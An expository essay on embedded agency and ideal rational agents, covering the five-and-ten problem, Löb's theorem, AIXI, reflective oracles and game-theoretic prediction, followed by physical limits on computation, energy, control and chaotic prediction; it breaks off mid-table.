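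An embedded agent is part of the environment it predicts and acts on. Demski and Garrabrant's example is a robot called Emmy, who is smaller than her world and so can't store an exact model of it. Her choice is part of that world, so it is unclear what she is comparing when she asks what would happen if she chose differently. She is also made of the same kind of parts as everything around her, so the world can change her and she can change herself.

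### A world too big to model

An exact model of the world would have to include an exact model of Emmy, including her model of the world. She might instead have a short description of the world, such as the laws of physics and a starting state, but be unable to work out most of its consequences. Logical induction addresses that kind of ignorance.

Most guarantees about learning from evidence assume realisability, meaning that the agent's prior gives some weight to the true environment. Suppose snow blocks the pass at random on half of all mornings, but the traveller considers only two possibilities, 30% and 70%, and starts out thinking them equally likely. Each blocked morning multiplies the odds in favour of 70% by 7/3, and each open one divides them by 7/3. The traveller is therefore 98.6% sure of 70% whenever blocked mornings are ahead by five, and just as sure of 30% whenever open mornings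 are. Both leads keep recurring, so the traveller's beliefs never settle.

Even without realisability, if a prior gives some hypothesis a weight of 1/8, the agent's total logarithmic score never falls more than log₂ 8 = 3 bits behind that hypothesis. Demski and Garrabrant therefore say that AIXI predicts almost as well as any computable predictor, even if the world is not computable. But the known theorems about how well AIXI acts do assume realisability.

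### Five dollars or ten

An agent can choose a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it cares only about money. It knows its own program and the program of its world. The world pays $5 if the agent takes the five and $10 if it takes the ten. The agent works as follows:

- It spends a long time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y".
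- If it finds a proof in which x is larger than y, it takes the five.
- Otherwise, it takes the ten.

If the search is long enough, the agent takes the five, even though it seems that no proof that taking the five is better could exist, and so the agent should take the ten. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the five it gets $5, and if it takes the ten it gets $0".

1. Suppose P has a proof. The agent finds it, sees that 5 is larger than 0, and takes the five.
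2. The world then pays $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The second half is true as well, because the agent doesn't take the ten. In ordinary logic, "if X then Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false.
4. So if P has a proof, P is true. The agent's formal system can prove this itself, because the argument only traces what two short programs do.
5. Martin Löb proved in 1955 that if a system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can also prove P. In symbols, with □ for "has a proof", □(□P → P) → □P.
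6. So P has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the five.

Everything the agent has proved is true. It would have received $10 if it had taken the ten, but it never learns this because its conclusion about the ten leads it to reject that option.

The example is slightly contrived, because the agent is programmed to take the five when it finds a proof. Demski and Garrabrant also consider an agent that takes the better bill according to the first proof it finds. In this simple world, the shortest proofs give the correct amounts, so the agent takes the ten. If someone rewrites the world's program so that it pays the same amounts but is harder to analyse, the misleading proof can be shorter than the proofs of the correct amounts.

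Agents that use probabilities run into a different obstacle. If the traveller is certain to take the pass, then P(valley) = 0, and the chance of arriving by dinner given the valley road is

P(dinner | valley) = P(dinner and valley) ÷ P(valley) = 0 ÷ 0

If an agent is slightly uncertain about its own actions, the expected result of each action is defined, but it can still be misleading. Suppose the robot Emmy always goes left unless a cosmic ray damages her circuits, which happens one time in a million. If she went right, she would have to be damaged, and a damaged robot does badly on any road. She would therefore expect a bad result from going right even if the right-hand road were better.

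Emmy could instead try each action occasionally, at random moments she can't predict, and learn from the results. This works in many cases, but it can mislead her about what would happen if she took an action regularly. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an applicant for a job as a security guard and an interviewer who can read the applicant's program. A single random theft may do the applicant little harm, because the interviewer couldn't foresee it or doesn't think a freak event is worth punishing, but the interviewer wouldn't hire an applicant whose policy was to steal.

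### When someone else can predict the choice

The interviewer responds to the applicant's policy, including what the applicant would do in situations that never arise. Demski and Garrabrant describe a card game with the same feature. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, under a rule that rewards honesty, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob can't see Alice's face, but he is good at working out how she reasons.

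| Alice's policy | Loss with a low card | Loss with a high card | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show only low cards | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |
| Never show the card | $0.25 | $0.25 | $0.25 |

Before the draw, Alice does best to commit to never showing the card. If she then draws a low card, showing it would reduce her loss from 25 cents to nothing. But if she is the kind of player who shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high.

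Choosing the best action at each step gave the traveller the same result as choosing the best policy at the start, but for Alice the results differ. Under updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent does whatever its earlier self would have committed it to, so Alice keeps the low card hidden. The theory requires the earlier self to foresee every situation, which an agent smaller than its world can't do.

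### Trusting a successor

Emmy may also be able to rewrite her program or build a more capable successor. She would have to trust reasoning she couldn't predict in detail, because a successor would add little if she could predict all its conclusions.

Löb's theorem also makes it hard for an agent to trust its successors. Suppose Emmy approves a successor only if she can prove that it will act well, and the successor acts on whatever it proves in the same formal system. She would like to prove that, for every claim P, if the successor proves P, then P is true. By Löb's theorem, a system that could prove this for every P could prove every P, including the false ones. An agent that trusts its later selves without such a proof may put off a task forever, because a later self can always do it. According to Demski and Garrabrant, the existing solutions cover only limited kinds of agent, such as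 those that aim for a result above some threshold.

### Which failures of AIXI have proofs

Wyeth and Hutter tried to prove common claims that AIXI would fail as an embedded agent. Their results mostly concern a variant they call joint AIXI, which applies Solomonoff's prior to the whole record of actions and observations, as if one program had produced both. The agent's actions are then also evidence about which program is running, so a hypothesis gains weight when it predicts those actions well.

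Wyeth and Hutter test joint AIXI in a simple environment where the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives the same digit as its reward. They prove that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's predictor never fully learns this rule. The probability it gives to the whole run of correct rewards approaches zero, whereas under AIXI's own prior it stays above a fixed positive number.

The proof needs an adversary to choose the actions, and no program can generate the sequence of actions. A running agent would choose its own actions and might never produce such a sequence. Wyeth and Hutter therefore leave open whether joint AIXI would behave badly in reasonable environments.

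They also find a partial remedy, which is to scale up the predictor's probabilities for the next digit so that they add up to 1. The probabilities can add up to less than 1 because some programs stop producing output. For example, probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.75 and 0.25. With this change, the predictor eventually learns any computable environment that involves no chance, whatever actions the adversary chooses. Whether it would learn environments that do involve chance is an open problem.

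Other familiar complaints about AIXI remain informal. AIXI treats its policy as fixed, so it never considers that something in the environment might overwrite that policy. Wyeth and Hutter say that a general intelligence would presumably need to know that physical laws govern its own computations, but they prove no theorem about what AIXI would do when its hardware is at risk. They also mention a 2012 model by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, in which the agent is a collection of bits inside the machine that computes the universe. Such an agent can be altered, but Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the model assumes enough to be a useful theory of intelligence.

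### Two players who predict each other

In matching pennies, two players choose heads or tails at the same time. Player A wins if the choices match, and player B wins if they differ. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's policy is a best reply to the other's. With equal stakes, the only equilibrium is for both to choose at random with equal chances of heads and tails. If both know the stakes, each can perfectly predict the other's probability of choosing heads, which is 50%.

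The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players of a repeated game can learn to predict one another and come close to a Nash equilibrium. This happens if every player chooses best replies and has a prior that contains a grain of truth, meaning that it gives positive probability to the strategies the others are actually using.

John Nachbar argued in 1997 that plausible priors rarely meet the condition. For example, suppose each player looks only one round ahead and believes that the other plays heads with some fixed but unknown probability. If B has played heads six times in ten rounds, A might put the chance that B plays heads next at 7/12, or 58%. A then plays heads for certain, while B, reasoning in the same way, expects A to choose at random. As the record grows, both players switch between playing heads for certain and playing tails for certain. Neither plays with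 the fixed probability that the other is trying to estimate, so neither prior contains a grain of truth.

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, prove a more general result that holds for any prior and any way of learning from observed actions. In their example, the players win snacks, and neither knows how much the other likes each one. Suppose these are B's utilities:

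| | B plays heads | B plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| A plays heads | Buys A an ice cream: −1.1 | Drinks a coke: 1.2 |
| A plays tails | Eats a bag of chips: 1.0 | Buys A a milkshake: −1.0 |

If B assigns probability q to A playing heads, then heads is worth 1 − 2.1q to B and tails is worth 2.2q − 1. These are equal only when q = 2/4.3, or about 0.465. If q is 0.47, tails is worth 0.034 and heads 0.013, so a perfectly rational B plays tails for certain. If A predicts this, A also plays tails, and B's forecast of a 47% chance of heads is badly wrong.

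Both players can be right only if at least one of them chooses at random, which a perfectly rational player does only when exactly indifferent between options. After any given record of play, B's prior and learning rule produce a single forecast, which can't depend on A's utilities because B doesn't know them. If B's own utilities are drawn at random from a continuous range, the chance that this forecast leaves B exactly indifferent is zero.

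The proof also covers players who care about the future. One player's gain is nearly the other's loss, and either can roughly break even by tossing a coin, so if both predicted well for a long stretch, neither could expect to gain much. Each would then have to keep choosing at random, since the other would exploit anything more predictable. That again requires exact indifference, which has probability zero. So, with probability one, at least one player's average squared forecasting error never shrinks to zero.

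In their manuscript, Foster and Young say the errors happen in almost every round. The abstract of the published version, *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), claims only that they happen "a positive fraction of the time", which fits the theorem better. An onlooker may still find regularities that the players miss, such as long-run frequencies of heads and tails that match an equilibrium.

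Foster and Young's theorem covers only perfectly rational players, so it doesn't rule out accurate mutual prediction between players who accept a small loss. Suppose both players toss fair coins and forecast 50%. Their forecasts are exactly right. B could get 0.10 by playing tails but averages 0.025 by tossing a coin, so B gives up 0.075 a round.

### The grain of truth problem

In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein look for a large class of policies that contains the best replies of agents whose priors cover that same class. Small classes with this property are easy to find. In each round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. For this game, one small class consists of the policies that cooperate until some chosen round, or until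 the other player defects, and defect from then on. The best reply to any mixture of these policies is also in the class. If tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move, is added, the best reply is no longer always in the class.

AIXI has this problem in an extreme form. No program can compute AIXI's actions, so a world containing another AIXI is outside AIXI's prior, and the usual guarantee that its predictions improve doesn't apply. Adding the missing policy to the prior doesn't help. Meulemans and colleagues explain that if player 2 adds player 1's policy to its prior, player 2's best reply may change. Player 1 must then add the new reply to its own prior, which may change player 1's policy, and so on. The players need a class of policies that already contains every policy this process could produce.

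Running each other's programs doesn't work either, because A's program would run B's, which would run A's, without end. Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano found a way to avoid this in *Reflective Oracles* (2015). In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the same oracle.

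Each question to the oracle is whether a given program outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle must answer "yes" if it does, and "no" if the program outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p. In the remaining cases, when the probability of outputting 1 is exactly p or the program may run forever without an output, the oracle can answer at random.

This freedom prevents a contradiction. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether the program is more likely to output 1 than 0, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". If the oracle answered "yes" 70% of the time, the program would output 1 only 30% of the time, and the rules would require the oracle to always answer "no". If it always answered "no", the program would always output 1, and the required answer would be "yes". If it answers "yes" exactly half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time,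 which satisfies the rules. The predictors that the diagonal argument defeats lack this freedom because they must make a definite guess.

An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions. If heads is worth 0.7 and tails 0.4, the agent builds a program that outputs 1 with probability (0.7 − 0.4 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.65 and asks whether this probability is above one half. The oracle must answer "yes", so the agent plays heads. If the actions have equal value, the program's probability is exactly one half and the oracle can answer at random. In matching pennies with equal stakes, the oracle's rules then force both players to play heads exactly half the time. If B played heads 60% of the time, A would always play heads, so B would always play tails, which contradicts the 60%. In the game with snacks, the oracle would make A play heads 2/4.3 of the time, which makes heads and tails equally good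 for B.

Leike and colleagues prove that the class of policies computable with a reflective oracle includes every ordinary computable policy and the best responses of agents whose prior covers the whole class. If all the agents know a computable environment and one another's policies, they can play a Nash equilibrium. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives the full proofs for the case of several agents.

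This doesn't contradict Foster and Young. They draw utilities from a continuous range, and programs can compute almost none of the numbers in such a range. Leike and colleagues assume that a program can compute the rewards, so their games have probability zero in Foster and Young's set-up.

### When the players don't know the game

A grain of truth isn't enough if the agents must also learn what game they are playing. Leike and colleagues give an example in which A repeats heads, heads, tails and B always plays heads, so A wins two rounds in three. Either player could win every round by changing policy, but neither does, because each has a dogmatic prior that makes any change look disastrous.

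Thompson sampling avoids this. The agent picks a hypothesis at random, with chances equal to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then picks again. These random choices make it explore enough to learn. Leike and colleagues prove that if all the agents do this in any computable environment, the chance that each one's policy is within any chosen margin of the best reply approaches 100% over time. The agents may still be wrong about situations that never arise. *Reflective Oracles* doesn't include this result, which depends on how the agents explore as well as on what they can compute.

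No program can be a reflective oracle, but a program can approximate one. At stage k, the program of Leike and colleagues handles only the first k questions, runs each program for at most k steps, and rounds the oracle's probability of answering "yes" to a multiple of 2^−k. These limits let it check whether its provisional answers are consistent. It then tries to extend them to another question, and revises them if it can't. The answers converge, so the oracle is limit computable.

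Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this approach, but it assumes unlimited computing power, so it leaves unclear what such an agent would gain by improving itself. All the agents must also consult the same oracle. In a game with several equilibria, such as two drivers choosing a side of the road, the oracle's answers can determine which equilibrium they play. Physical agents have no shared device that does this for every game they might meet.

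### Agents that predict themselves together with the world

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* uses reflective oracles to make Self-AIXI's model of its own policy consistent. Meulemans and colleagues merge the agent's model of itself with its model of the environment. Their agents have a prior over "universes", each of which predicts both what the agent will do and what it will observe. When the agent acts, it updates its beliefs on its own action and then on the result.

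The agent's choices can therefore be evidence about other agents. Suppose the agent plays a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. The agent thinks there is a 90% chance that the other player is a copy that will make the same choice, and a 10% chance that the other player will choose by tossing a coin.

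EU(cooperate) = 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 2.85

EU(defect) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2.5 = 1.15

The agent cooperates, and would do so whenever the chance that the other player is a copy is above one third. A causal decision theorist objects that the agent's choice doesn't affect the copy's. Defecting gives the agent 1 more whatever the other player does.

Meulemans and colleagues prefer the evidential calculation because it allows new forms of cooperation and because it fits AI models that predict actions and observations in one sequence. The cooperation shows that agents using this calculation can do well together, but a causal theorist can accept that and still deny that cooperating is rational for each of them. The fit with AI models concerns what is convenient to build.

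When an agent conditions on its own action, it again risks dividing by zero. To avoid this, Meulemans and colleagues require a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that the prior gives every possible history nonzero probability. A prior meets this requirement if it includes one universe where everything happens at random, but meeting it doesn't guarantee sensible estimates.

Suppose an agent choosing between the five and the ten considers only two universes. In the first, with a weight of 0.999, it always takes the five and gets $5. In the second, with a weight of 0.001, it picks a bill at random and gets $0 or $5 at random. Taking the ten is possible only in the second universe, so the agent expects $2.50 from the ten and almost $5 from the five. It takes the five, which makes the first universe look even more likely. A wider prior would include universes where the agent takes the ten and gets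 $10, but its choice would then depend on the weights of those universes.

For predictions to converge on the truth, the prior must also contain a grain of truth about the whole universe, including the agent. Joint AIXI's prior does not, because its hypotheses don't include its own behaviour. Meulemans and colleagues meet this requirement with a framework called Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence. One version extends reflective oracles. Another uses a "reflective universal inductor", a predictor whose hypotheses include programs that consult that same predictor, and Meulemans and colleagues prove that such a predictor exists. Agents with a grain of truth approach a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is the best reply given its beliefs, including those about how similar other agents are to it.

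These agents are embedded in the sense that their hypotheses about the world include the agents themselves. But they start with a prior over all computable universes and plan with unlimited computation, so they aren't smaller than their world in the way Emmy is.

### Whether the ideal contradicts itself

The five-and-ten problem is a fault in one method of choosing. Anyone looking at the two programs from outside can see that taking the ten is best, because an agent that takes it gets $10. The agent goes wrong because it relies on a statement about what taking the ten would bring, when that statement is true only because the agent doesn't take it. An ideal agent has to predict what would follow from each possible action, but an agent that knows its own choice can't always get those predictions from ordinary logic and conditional probability. Demski and Garrabrant point out that people have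 no trouble taking the ten, and that nobody has a satisfactory formal account of how they do it. The definition of the ideal is therefore incomplete, but not contradictory.

Foster and Young come closer to finding a contradiction, because they show that when every player steers perfectly, good prediction can be impossible. But an ideal rational agent only has to choose the best action on its evidence, and players who keep forecasting badly can still do that. A traveller can likewise choose the best route on the evidence and find the pass blocked by unlikely snow. The theorem does show that rational agents don't always learn to predict one another by watching. With reflective oracles, agents can be perfectly rational and predict one another correctly in every computable game, so the idea of several ideal agents in one world is consistent, at least for agents with such oracles.

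In Alice's game, the action with the highest expected utility is to show a low card, but the policy with the highest expected utility is to hide it. Both standards are consistent, but she can't meet both, so anyone who appeals to the ideal of a perfectly rational agent in a world with good predictors must say which standard they mean.

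## Limits set by physics and by what can be measured

Reflective oracles let ideal agents predict one another, but nobody can build such an oracle. Any real machine has limited matter and energy, and it learns about the world through instruments of limited precision. Physicists have worked out upper limits on how much computing and control such a machine could achieve.

### The energy needed to erase a bit

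In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information releases heat of at least

k_B T ln 2

where T is the temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At 300 K, roughly room temperature, this is 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, explains the reasoning. The basic laws of motion never turn two different states into the same state. When a computer resets a bit to 0 whether it held 0 or 1, the difference between the two cases must survive somewhere. If no other part of the computer records it, it ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

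Landauer's minimum applies only when information is lost. The operation AND loses information because an output of 0 could come from three different pairs of inputs, while NOT loses none because its input can be worked out from its output. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can do any computation using only reversible steps, so in principle computing needs no minimum amount of energy. In practice machines make errors, and correcting an error means erasing information, which takes at least the energy Landauer calculated.

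### Speed, storage and distance

To find the limit on speed, Lloyd imagines a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. A quantum system with average energy E takes at least πħ/2E seconds to change into a state that is fully distinguishable from the one before, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant. The computer can therefore perform at most

2E / πħ

operations per second. If its whole mass counts as energy, E = mc² = 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, and the limit is 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Dividing the work among many processors doesn't raise the total, because each processor then has less energy and runs more slowly.

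Hans Bremermann had proposed a similar limit in the 1960s, mc²/h, where h is 2πħ. For one kilogram, this is 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second, exactly a quarter of Lloyd's figure. According to Lloyd, critics objected that Bremermann had misinterpreted the quantum relation between energy and time.

Jacob Bekenstein found a limit on storage. A ball of radius R that contains energy E can hold at most

2πRE / (ħc ln 2)

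bits. For a kilogram in a one-litre ball, this is 1.6 × 10⁴² bits. Lloyd estimates that his computer could actually store about 2 × 10³¹ bits, by counting the possible states of the radiation that would fill it. Only a black hole reaches Bekenstein's limit, and a black hole of one kilogram is so small that it could hold just 3.8 × 10¹⁶ bits.

The speed of light limits how well the parts of a large computer can work together. Light takes a third of a nanosecond to travel 10 centimetres, and in that time each bit in Lloyd's computer could flip about ten billion times. Light would take 0.04 seconds to cross a computer as wide as the Earth, so a computer that size would be more like many separate machines than a single fast one.

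Nobody expects to reach these limits. Lloyd's computer would be a plasma at around a billion degrees, and removing its errors at full speed would use slightly more power than the Sun gives off. He estimates that ordinary matter storing one bit on each atomic nucleus could perform at most about 10⁴⁰ operations per second. Gravity may also lower the limits for the plasma computer. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* gives limits a thousand times lower than Lloyd's for parallel computing and a billion times lower for serial computing.

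### The distance from current hardware

*Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues, 2026) compares the energy computers use at several levels. The last column gives these figures divided by Landauer's minimum.

| Event | Energy in joules | Multiple of Landauer's minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing a bit at 300 K, in theory | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ | 1 |
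| Reliable switching, in theory | 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 140 |
| One switch of an advanced transistor | 3–5 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 10,000–17,000 |
| One multiplication and addition, logic only | 10⁻¹³ to 5 × 10⁻¹² | 35 million to 1.7 billion |
| One operation in a complete AI accelerator | 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻¹⁰ | 3.5 billion to 35 billion |

The second row is the practical minimum for ordinary logic. A switch that used only Landauer's minimum would keep flipping by accident, because thermal noise would be about as strong as the signal. Mamaluy and colleagues note that neural networks tolerate some errors and so might run below the practical minimum. The large jump between a transistor and a multiplication comes from the thousands of switches in each multiplication and the wires between them. Moving data to and from memory accounts for much of the rest.

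*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates how energy-efficient CMOS chips could become. Its central estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of 2023 chips. Each operation would still use over 70,000 times Landauer's minimum energy. The estimate excludes reversible designs, which might be more efficient.

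The gap in speed is much wider. Nvidia's H100, a processor from 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ sixteen-bit operations per second. Lloyd's one-kilogram computer could perform 5 × 10³⁵ times as many logical operations per second. Even if each sixteen-bit operation counts as 5,000 logical ones, Lloyd's computer would be 10³² times faster. Of the physical limits, only the speed of light already affects chip design. Ho and colleagues calculate that light travels 16 centimetres during one cycle of the H100's clock, so designers can't simply spread the parts out to save energy.

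Physical limits rule out some ways of building an ideal agent. The predictor that learns every quickly computable sequence by trying all short programs needs about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps after 100 observations. At one step per operation, Lloyd's computer would take 350 years. Each further observation multiplies the time by four, so 120 observations would take nearly 400 trillion years. Turning the Earth into such computers would allow only 41 more observations in the same time. A more efficient method might need far fewer steps, and physics sets no limit on how efficient a method can be.

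### An energy price for intelligence

Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, tries to derive a minimum energy for intelligence itself. He measures intelligence, I, as a weighted score on a finite set of tasks, a practical version of Legg and Hutter's formula. He then assumes that a system can score at most α points for each bit it erases. A system with score I must therefore erase at least I/α bits, and the energy it uses is at least

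E ≥ F k_B T ln 2 × I / α

where F is the factor by which its hardware exceeds Landauer's minimum. Dividing by the running time gives a minimum power.

If α is 10⁻²⁰, a system that scores 0.8 must erase 8 × 10¹⁹ bits, which takes at least 0.23 joules on perfect hardware. If a new algorithm gets the same score with a tenth of the erasures, α is ten times as large and the minimum falls to 0.023 joules. The formula therefore sets no fixed minimum energy for intelligence unless someone can show that α has a maximum.

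Perrier argues that planning must erase information because a planner merges many possible histories and overwrites its memory. Bennett's result casts doubt on this, because a reversible computer can record every intermediate step, copy out the answer, and then run backwards to clear the record without erasing anything. This takes extra time and memory but not a fixed amount of energy for each plan. Genewein and colleagues call Perrier's bounds rigorous, which is fair for the step from erasures to energy. The step from intelligence to erasures is an assumption, which Perrier lists among the limitations of his work. A sequel, *Watts-per-Intelligence Part II* (2026), allows the hardware a system learns on to have a different overhead from the hardware it later runs on.

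The human brain runs on about 20 watts. At Landauer's minimum energy per bit erased, that power would allow 7 × 10²¹ erasures per second. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) treats limits on this scale as "conceptual yardsticks far beyond current hardware" and suggests comparing real systems with each other on the same tasks.

### The cost of useless memories

Energy has a firmer connection with prediction. Still, Sivak and colleagues (2012), in *The thermodynamics of prediction*, consider any system that responds to a changing signal, such as a molecule whose shape depends on the chemicals around it. The system's state carries some information about the present signal, I_mem, and some about the next one, I_pred. When the signal changes, the energy that the system wastes on average is

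k_B T ln 2 × (I_mem − I_pred)

with information in bits. Over many changes, the total waste is at least the sum of these amounts.

Suppose a signal is on half the time and the molecule's shape records it almost perfectly, so that I_mem is one bit.

| Chance that the signal stays the same | I_pred, in bits | Energy wasted per step, in joules |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ |
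| 50% | 0 | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ |
| 10% | 0.53 | 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ |

The last row matches the second because a signal that nearly always changes is as predictable as one that nearly always stays the same. A memory wastes energy only to the extent that it doesn't help predict the next signal. Still and colleagues conclude that a system with a memory must predict to run as efficiently as possible. A system with no memory also avoids this waste, so efficiency alone doesn't require prediction.

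The result matters most for molecules. Still and colleagues mention kinesin, a protein that carries loads inside cells and gets about 20 k_B T of energy from each molecule of fuel. Wasting one bit would use up about 3.5% of that energy. For a transistor, the same waste is less than 0.01% of the energy it uses to switch once.

The formula also holds only under certain conditions. *Prediction and Power in Molecular Sensors* (2017) points out that the derivation requires that the system's free energy, roughly the energy it has available for work, fall as the system settles after each change. *Energy Dissipation and Information Flow in Coupled Markovian Systems* (Quenneville and Sivak, 2018) found that in simple models, useless memory accounts for all the waste only when the signal changes very slowly. The most important condition for agents is that the system must not affect the signal. A molecule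 that only responds to its surroundings meets it, but an agent that steers what it observes does not.

### How many responses a regulator needs

In 1956 Ross Ashby, who later co-authored the good regulator theorem, published a simpler rule that he called the law of requisite variety. Suppose a regulator faces D possible disturbances and has R possible responses. If different disturbances always lead to different outcomes under the same response, the number of outcomes is at least D/R.

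For example, the temperature outside a greenhouse may be any whole number from 1 to 8 degrees, and a heater adds to it.

| Heater settings, in degrees added | Temperatures that can occur inside |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 8 |
| 0, 4 | 5 to 8 |
| 0, 2, 4, 6 | 7 and 8 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 8 |

Doubling the number of settings halves the number of possible temperatures inside. Measured in bits, the uncertainty left in the outcome is at least the uncertainty in the disturbance minus the variety of the responses. This limit can fail when the condition isn't met. For example, the traveller who always takes the valley road copes with any amount of snow using a single response.

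Ashby's rule covers only the number of responses available, and choosing the right one usually takes information too. The heater's eight settings, for example, are not enough if it has no measurement of the outside temperature.

### Controlling one bit

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved how much that information can achieve. Open-loop control acts on a system without looking at it, while feedback control measures the system and chooses an action to suit. Let ΔH be the amount by which a controller reduces the system's entropy. Then

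ΔH(feedback) ≤ ΔH(open loop) + I(X; C)

where the open-loop term is the most that any action could achieve without a measurement, and I(X; C) is the information that the controller C gains about the system's state X. Each bit the controller learns can therefore remove at most one extra bit of uncertainty. The proof adds up the entropy of the system, the controller and their surroundings, which together can't lose any.

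Touchette and Lloyd illustrate this with a system that is in state 0 or 1, such as a coin under a cup. The controller can turn the coin over or leave it alone. If heads and tails are equally likely, the coin has one bit of entropy, and turning it over without looking leaves that entropy unchanged. A controller that looks first can turn the coin over whenever it shows tails, so the coin always ends up heads. Looking gives the controller one bit of information, which it uses to remove one bit of entropy.

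Now suppose the controller misreads the coin 10% of the time. Its measurement gives it 0.53 bits of information. It turns the coin over whenever it reads tails, so the coin ends up heads 90% of the time, with 0.47 bits of entropy left. The controller has again removed exactly as much entropy as it gained information.

A device that forces the coin to heads from either position needs no measurement, but it erases a bit and so must release at least 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. A controller can therefore reduce uncertainty either by gathering information or by passing entropy to the surroundings. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* adds that the open-loop term must cover every possible starting distribution, because a measurement changes the distribution the controller faces.

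These bounds limit how certain an outcome can be, not how good it is. In the trapped miners example, one bit tells the rescuer which shaft the miners are in and raises the expected number of survivors from 90 to 100, while one bit about a coin might be worth nothing. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) reports that Delvenne and Sandberg have extended the analysis to some other measures of cost. It also applies information theory to reducing the drag of a turbulent flow along a wall.

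### Chaos and pinball

Some systems turn tiny uncertainties into large ones. In a chaotic system, a small error grows roughly as

error(t) = error(0) × e^(t/τ)

where τ is the time in which it grows e-fold, or about 2.7 times. If the largest acceptable error is Δ, a forecast remains useful for

t = τ ln(Δ / error(0))

Measuring a million times more precisely extends the forecast by τ ln(10⁶), or about 14τ, where τ is the time errors take to grow e-fold. If τ is one day, that is about two extra weeks, and another million-fold improvement adds only two more.

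*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Jeffrey Heninger, 2023) uses this to argue that there is a limit to how well even an arbitrarily intelligent player can do. It simplifies the game to a ball bouncing without friction between three round bumpers, each with a radius R of 2 centimetres and at least L = 5 centimetres from the next. The player launches the ball and tries to keep it bouncing between the bumpers for as long as possible.

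Imagine two balls that travel side by side, a tiny distance d apart, towards the same bumper. Because the bumper is curved, they hit it at points where its surface faces slightly different directions. These directions differ by an angle of at least d/R. A reflection doubles that angle, so by the time the balls reach the next bumper they are at least 2Ld/R apart, which is 5d. Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by five or more. If the ball's starting position is uncertain by the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, then after 12 bounces the error is

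5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ = 0.024 metres

This is larger than a bumper's radius, so nobody can tell whether the ball will hit the next bumper. More calculation doesn't help, since the geometry is already simple.

Heisenberg's uncertainty principle allows a precision of about 10⁻¹⁷ metres for an 80-gram pinball moving at a metre per second. This is ten million times finer than the width of an atom, which Heninger mistakenly gives as the limit. Vibrating atoms and rough surfaces would make such precision useless in practice. The mistake hardly affects his conclusion, because a ten-million-fold improvement in precision extends the forecast only from 12 bounces to about 22.

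An ideal rational agent couldn't predict the bounces either, but it could still give the right probabilities for where the ball might go, and those probabilities can be useful. AI Impacts, the research group that published Heninger's argument, notes that people can often predict the statistics of chaotic motion even when they can't predict the motion itself.

### Steering instead of forecasting

Professional pinball players score far better than beginners even though they can't predict the bounces either. Heninger explains that they keep the ball out of the chaotic part of the table by catching it on a flipper, then aiming it up a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flippers. He thinks this supports his view, since the players succeed only where the motion is predictable. A commenter in the discussion of *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball* replies that control usually works this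 way, and that it is foolish to get into situations that require genius when you could have avoided them.

An agent can sometimes control chaotic motion directly, too. Touchette and Lloyd consider a standard example of chaos, the equation

xₙ₊₁ = r xₙ (1 − xₙ)

in which each value of x determines the next. With r = 4, the distance between two nearby values doubles at each step on average. A controller that can make small changes to r can keep x near a chosen value, but it has to measure x at every step. They prove that it needs at least as many bits per step as the motion adds in uncertainty, which here is one. To keep x within an interval, it must locate x each time to within half that interval.

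The same reasoning gives a figure for pinball. Each bounce multiplies the error by at least five, so a player who could nudge the ball after every bounce would need at least log₂ 5 = 2.3 bits of information per bounce. Compare two ways of keeping the ball within 2 centimetres of a planned path for 100 bounces:

| Method | Precision needed | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| Launch the ball and leave it alone | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷² metres, once | 232 bits at the start |
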